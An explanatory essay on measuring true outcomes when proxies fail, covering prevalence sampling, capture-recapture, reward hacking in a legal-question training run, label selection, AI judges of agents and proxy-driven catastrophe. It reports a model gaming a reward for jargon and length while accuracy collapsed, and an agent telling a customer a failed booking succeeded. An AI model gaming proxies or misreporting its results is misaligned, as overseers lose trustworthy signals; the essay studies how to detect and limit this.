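*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the prevalence of such content every day from a labelled sample. Items with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to be selected, and the calculation corrects for these unequal chances. In three policy areas, using the risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violations with the same number of labels. If the score gets worse at recognising violations, the estimate becomes less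 precise but stays unbiased. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, moderate use of the score narrowed the 95 percent interval by about 46 percent, but very heavy use made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did, because a few rarely selected items then counted for too much.

Pinterest uses a language model to label the samples, which costs about 95 percent less than human review. But even rare labelling errors matter when violations are rare. Suppose a labeller catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless views. If the true prevalence is 0.05 percent, the measured figure will be about 0.145 percent, nearly three times too high. A platform that knows both error rates can correct for them:

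true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f)/(r − f)

Here r is the share of violations the labeller catches and f is the share of harmless views it flags. The correction is sensitive to errors in f. If f is 0.12 percent but the platform assumes 0.1 percent, the corrected estimate will be 44 percent too high, and running the labeller on more views won't reduce the error. Estimating an f of 0.1 percent to within 20 percent would take about 96,000 harmless views with reliable labels, by the same arithmetic as before.

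If reviewers find no violations in a sample of n views, they can still estimate an upper limit on prevalence. The 95 percent limit is about 3/n, so 7,500 views without a violation would show that prevalence is probably below 0.04 percent. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company publishes only upper limits for very rare violations. Meta also leaves private messages out of its samples, so labeling more samples would not reveal harm there.

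### Estimating what a search missed

A second method, capture-recapture, compares two searches for the same kind of case. The Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord, and epidemiologists now use it to estimate how many cases their registers miss.

Suppose a fraud-detection system finds 400 cases, an independent search finds 100, and four cases appear in both. The system had found four of the 100 cases in the second search, so its coverage is about 4 percent. If 400 cases are 4 percent of the total, the total is 10,000. In general,

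N = n₁ × n₂/m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases the two searches found and m is the number in both.

This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only four matches. One more match would lower it to 8,000, and one fewer would raise it to about 13,300. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula that corrects for small samples. In the fraud example, the corrected formula gives about 8,100, with a 95 percent interval from 1,800 to 14,400. If the second search had found 1,000 cases, 40 of them also in the first, the interval would narrow to about 7,000 to 12,500.

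A larger sample does not help if both searches find the same easy cases. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 frauds are easy to find and 8,000 are hard.

| | Real cases | Found by the system | Found by the second search | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 | 360 | 80 | 14.4 |
| Hard | 8,000 | 40 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 14.5 |

The formula now gives a total of about 2,760 cases instead of 10,000, and the system appears to find 14.5 percent of fraud instead of 4 percent, even though neither search used the other's results. This error disappears if one search is equally likely to find every case, because its finds are then a fair sample of all cases. A modest random sample can therefore be a better second search than a big investigation that relies on the same clues as the first.

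Two sources can also overlap because the same people supply both. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that French hospital doctors who record a diagnosis often notify the disease registers too, which makes the estimated total too low. It recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can test for such links. Too little overlap makes the estimate too high. For example, users can't report a post that a platform has already deleted, so comparing reports with deletions would overestimate the total.

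*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) tested the method on workplace deaths in Norway, which employers must report by law. For 2000 to 2003, the labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths in land-based industries and the mortality register 141, with 98 in both. That overlap implies a total of 246. Using the public compensation register in place of the mortality register gave an estimate of 265. The researchers then combined four registers and found 246 different deaths.

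Gjertsen and colleagues conclude that the estimates were highly valid. The result is encouraging, but 246 is a minimum because all four registers could have missed the same death, so the exact match between the two figures is partly luck. The inspectorate had missed at least 75 deaths, so death records also need checking before anyone uses them as an external anchor.

The method takes little work when the registers already exist, but somebody has to match the records. Norway's registers all used national identity numbers. Without them, a misspelt name could make one death look like two, which would reduce the overlap and raise the estimate.

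Comparing registers can also show whose injuries go unrecorded. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* estimates that about 13,500 injuries were missing from two registers that together held 82,949. Under-reporting was 50 percent higher among workers in precarious jobs than in standard ones. If workers who fear for their jobs report injuries to neither register, the real gap is larger.

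### Tracking divergence during training

Finding out when a signal began to fail requires more than one sample. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) measured how a proxy related to the outcome throughout a training run. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. They also recorded a "true reward" that did not affect training: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

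Their divergence measure is a rolling correlation:

Dₜ = corr(proxy reward, true reward) over the latest 128 responses

A correlation near 1 means responses with a higher proxy reward tend to be the correct ones, and a correlation near 0 means the proxy reward does not predict correctness. The correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.020, while the average proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 to 7.2 percent.

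The share of the model's responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 11 percent. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, but responses had grown to the 256-token limit, so Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had learned not to answer or had run out of space. They trained one model once, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

With only 128 responses in the window, chance would often produce correlations between about −0.17 and 0.17 even if the two rewards were unrelated, so −0.020 is evidence of no relation rather than a negative one. A correlation can also fail to show a decline that affects every response equally, because the responses that look better may still be the better ones.

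Sahoo and Shenk therefore also compared the gains in average proxy reward and average true reward. To put the two on a common scale, they assumed that both moved together during the first tenth of training. But accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions was already falling in that period, from 50 percent at step 15 to 33 percent at step 45 of 476. A developer using this method should check the proxy against true answers during the starting period.

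Both comparisons require some true outcomes. The researchers had correct answers for every question, but a developer without them could label a random sample of responses each week. The researchers also tried a diagnostic that needed no answers, which scored how much a response looked like a lawyer's work. The score depended mostly on length, which the training rewarded, so it rose almost to its maximum as accuracy collapsed. Another check tested whether the names of cited cases had a plausible form, but could not show whether the cases existed. All 12 case names it extracted after training passed. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors.

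### Buying true labels where they matter most

Correct answers can also improve training. When a model trains on the answer it gives most often to each question, a correct label helps most where that answer is wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called CARE, which obtains correct answers for only 20 percent of the training examples.

For each problem, CARE uses a small classifier to estimate whether the majority answer is right, based on the model's internal activity, the spread of its answers and the length of its responses. CARE trains on the majority answers the classifier rates most likely to be right, giving less weight to doubtful ones. A second classifier ranks the remaining problems by how much a correct label would change the training signal. CARE gets labels for the highest-ranked problems and drops the rest.

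Suppose five of eight responses give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. If the correct answer is 15, a label moves the reward from the five responses that gave 12 to the two that gave 15. If the correct answer is 20, the label removes the reward for 12, but there is no correct response to reward instead. On the method's scale, the first correction scores about 5.3 and the second about 2.8.

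The table shows average scores on six sets of maths problems.

| Model | Majority answers only | 20% of labels, chosen at random | 20% of labels, CARE | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

CARE closed 55 to 88 percent of the gap between training on majority answers alone and training on all true labels. With true labels for 40 percent of the problems, it matched full labelling on the smallest model. Labelling a random 20 percent of the problems hardly helped, because the model kept learning from wrong majority answers to the rest.

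Much of CARE's advantage comes from dropping those problems. The comparison methods improved when Wang and colleagues trained them only on the examples with true labels, although CARE still beat most of them.

The labels CARE collects are a poor basis for estimating how often the model is right. CARE selects problems the model is predicted to get wrong and never labels the majority answers it classifies as reliable, so it can miss mistakes among those answers. Pinterest can correct for its uneven sampling because every item has a known chance of selection, but CARE gives many problems no chance. A developer would need a separate random sample to measure accuracy.

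### Rubrics built from real outcomes

True outcomes can also help a developer write better instructions for an AI judge. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) did this for AI customer service agents in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. A program checks the final state of a database to see whether an agent succeeded. In a live system such a check may be too slow or risky, so developers may want a judge that reads only the record of what the agent did.

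The researchers started with a general rubric, or list of criteria, and had a small model use it to judge 85 runs with known results. When a verdict was wrong, a model given the true result rewrote the rubric to describe the evidence the judge had missed. They used another 26 runs to choose the best version of the rubric and tested it on 62 new runs, 52 of which had failed.

The judge passed nine of the 52 failures with the general rubric and six with the new one. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe the drop as about half. In one of the three cases the new rubric caught, a booking had failed because the payment amounts did not add up, but the agent told the customer it had succeeded.

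This evidence is weak. The two versions of the judge disagreed on only three runs, and if neither rubric were better, all three would favour the same one about a quarter of the time. Both versions passed only two of the ten successful runs. Rejecting every run would have been correct 84 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the new rubric. On a second task, online shopping, the judge's false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47 with the new rubric, and its scores were further from the true ones on average.

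Building a rubric from known outcomes is still reasonable, and people can read the rubric and correct it. But Quinn and colleagues tested the judge on agents that nobody had trained to satisfy it. If developers used its verdicts as a reward, agents could learn to produce whatever evidence the rubric requires, so the developers would have to compare its verdicts with new outcomes.

### Protecting a check

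A check works at first because nobody has tried to satisfy it, so its mistakes are unrelated to what the judged system is trying to do. Once success depends on passing the check, the system has a reason to look for those mistakes. Keyword searches of Meta's Ad Library became less informative in this way after the company learned which words regulators used.

Secrecy makes a check harder to prepare for. In Gujarat, the colleges gave no warning of their back-checks, so neither auditors nor plants knew which readings would be repeated. Zhou's comparison with the correct answers stayed useful because it never affected the training. Pinterest similarly uses its prevalence labels only to measure, never to remove posts. This reduces the direct pressure on the labels, though managers may still want the measured prevalence to fall.

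Secret checks are harder to challenge when they are wrong, and they become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer tests 100 equally good models on the same 400 hidden questions, and each model has a 50 percent chance of answering any question correctly. The top scorer will get about 56 percent by luck. If the developer keeps choosing the top scorer, the test will overstate the chosen models' ability even though nobody has seen the questions.

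Rotating the items a test checks limits how much people gain from learning what was on it before. If an inspector always examines the same five safety features, a factory can prepare those five and neglect the rest. If the inspector instead draws five at random from a list of 50, a factory that has prepared ten has only about a one in 8,400 chance that all five will be among them. Changing the items makes results harder to compare from year to year, so some have to be repeated, and those become easier to predict. Rotation also can't detect a hazard that is missing from the list.

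To score well without improving the outcome, a system judged by several measures has to find a way to raise each one directly. Using several measures works best if they fail for different reasons, unlike the AI judges on Zhou's panel, which tended to accept the same plausible mistakes. If an agency adds the measures together, a large gain on an easy one can hide a loss on an important one, so it should also set a minimum for each. But each additional measure costs money and may leave staff unsure which one to put first.

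Weaker incentives reduce the reward for manipulation, but also for real improvement. English hospital waiting times, for example, fell when penalties were strong. Weaker incentives are safer when a regulator cannot protect the check, but a regulator that can audit the results well can use stronger ones.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

Developers can also limit how well an AI system pursues a proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy prove that under certain conditions a simple proxy can help a constrained agent but lead a highly capable one to catastrophe.

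They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is an agent that acts without knowing anything about its surroundings or its designer's wishes. It is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. The second is an agent that competently pursues an arbitrary goal. It is much more dangerous because it may rearrange the world in ways its designer would hate.

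Their first theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's true preferences that a proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D/a

Here a is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the threshold is above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary goal has a value of 0.01 and a is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 billion bits.

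That is about 290 megabytes, which a developer might be able to collect. Marklund and colleagues argue that a real agent would need far more, because describing one safe outcome could take terabytes and the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first was impossible. Their estimate is informal and isn't part of the proof.

The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. The designer fixes the proxy in advance and uses it to score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The agent knows its environment and finds the best strategy for the proxy. The true values of different outcomes are independent, so we learn nothing about an outcome from knowing that a similar one is good. An outcome's value is also unrelated to whether the agent can reach it. In reality, similar outcomes often have similar values, and people rely on this when they teach a model with examples.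 A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but the requirement remains large if a capable agent is unlikely to be able to reach any particular group.

Marklund and colleagues' "Goldilocks' Law" is about a constrained agent, which gains from a higher proxy reward but is penalized for moving away from the harmless baseline. They prove that however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of constraint will do better than that baseline. They assume that the numbers of strategies and outcomes are finite, and that some baseline strategies can turn out better than others. They don't show how to find a suitable proxy and constraint, or that most proxies would work.

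Developers constrain a model by penalising departures from its original behaviour or by stopping training early. With either method, they give up some of what a more capable system could achieve. Marklund and colleagues also suggest revising the objective as the designer sees what the agent does, though their theorems do not cover this. To stop training early, developers need to know when to stop. In the legal experiment, accuracy was falling by step 30 while the proxy reward continued to climb, so the researchers could have known when to stop only by checking the answers.
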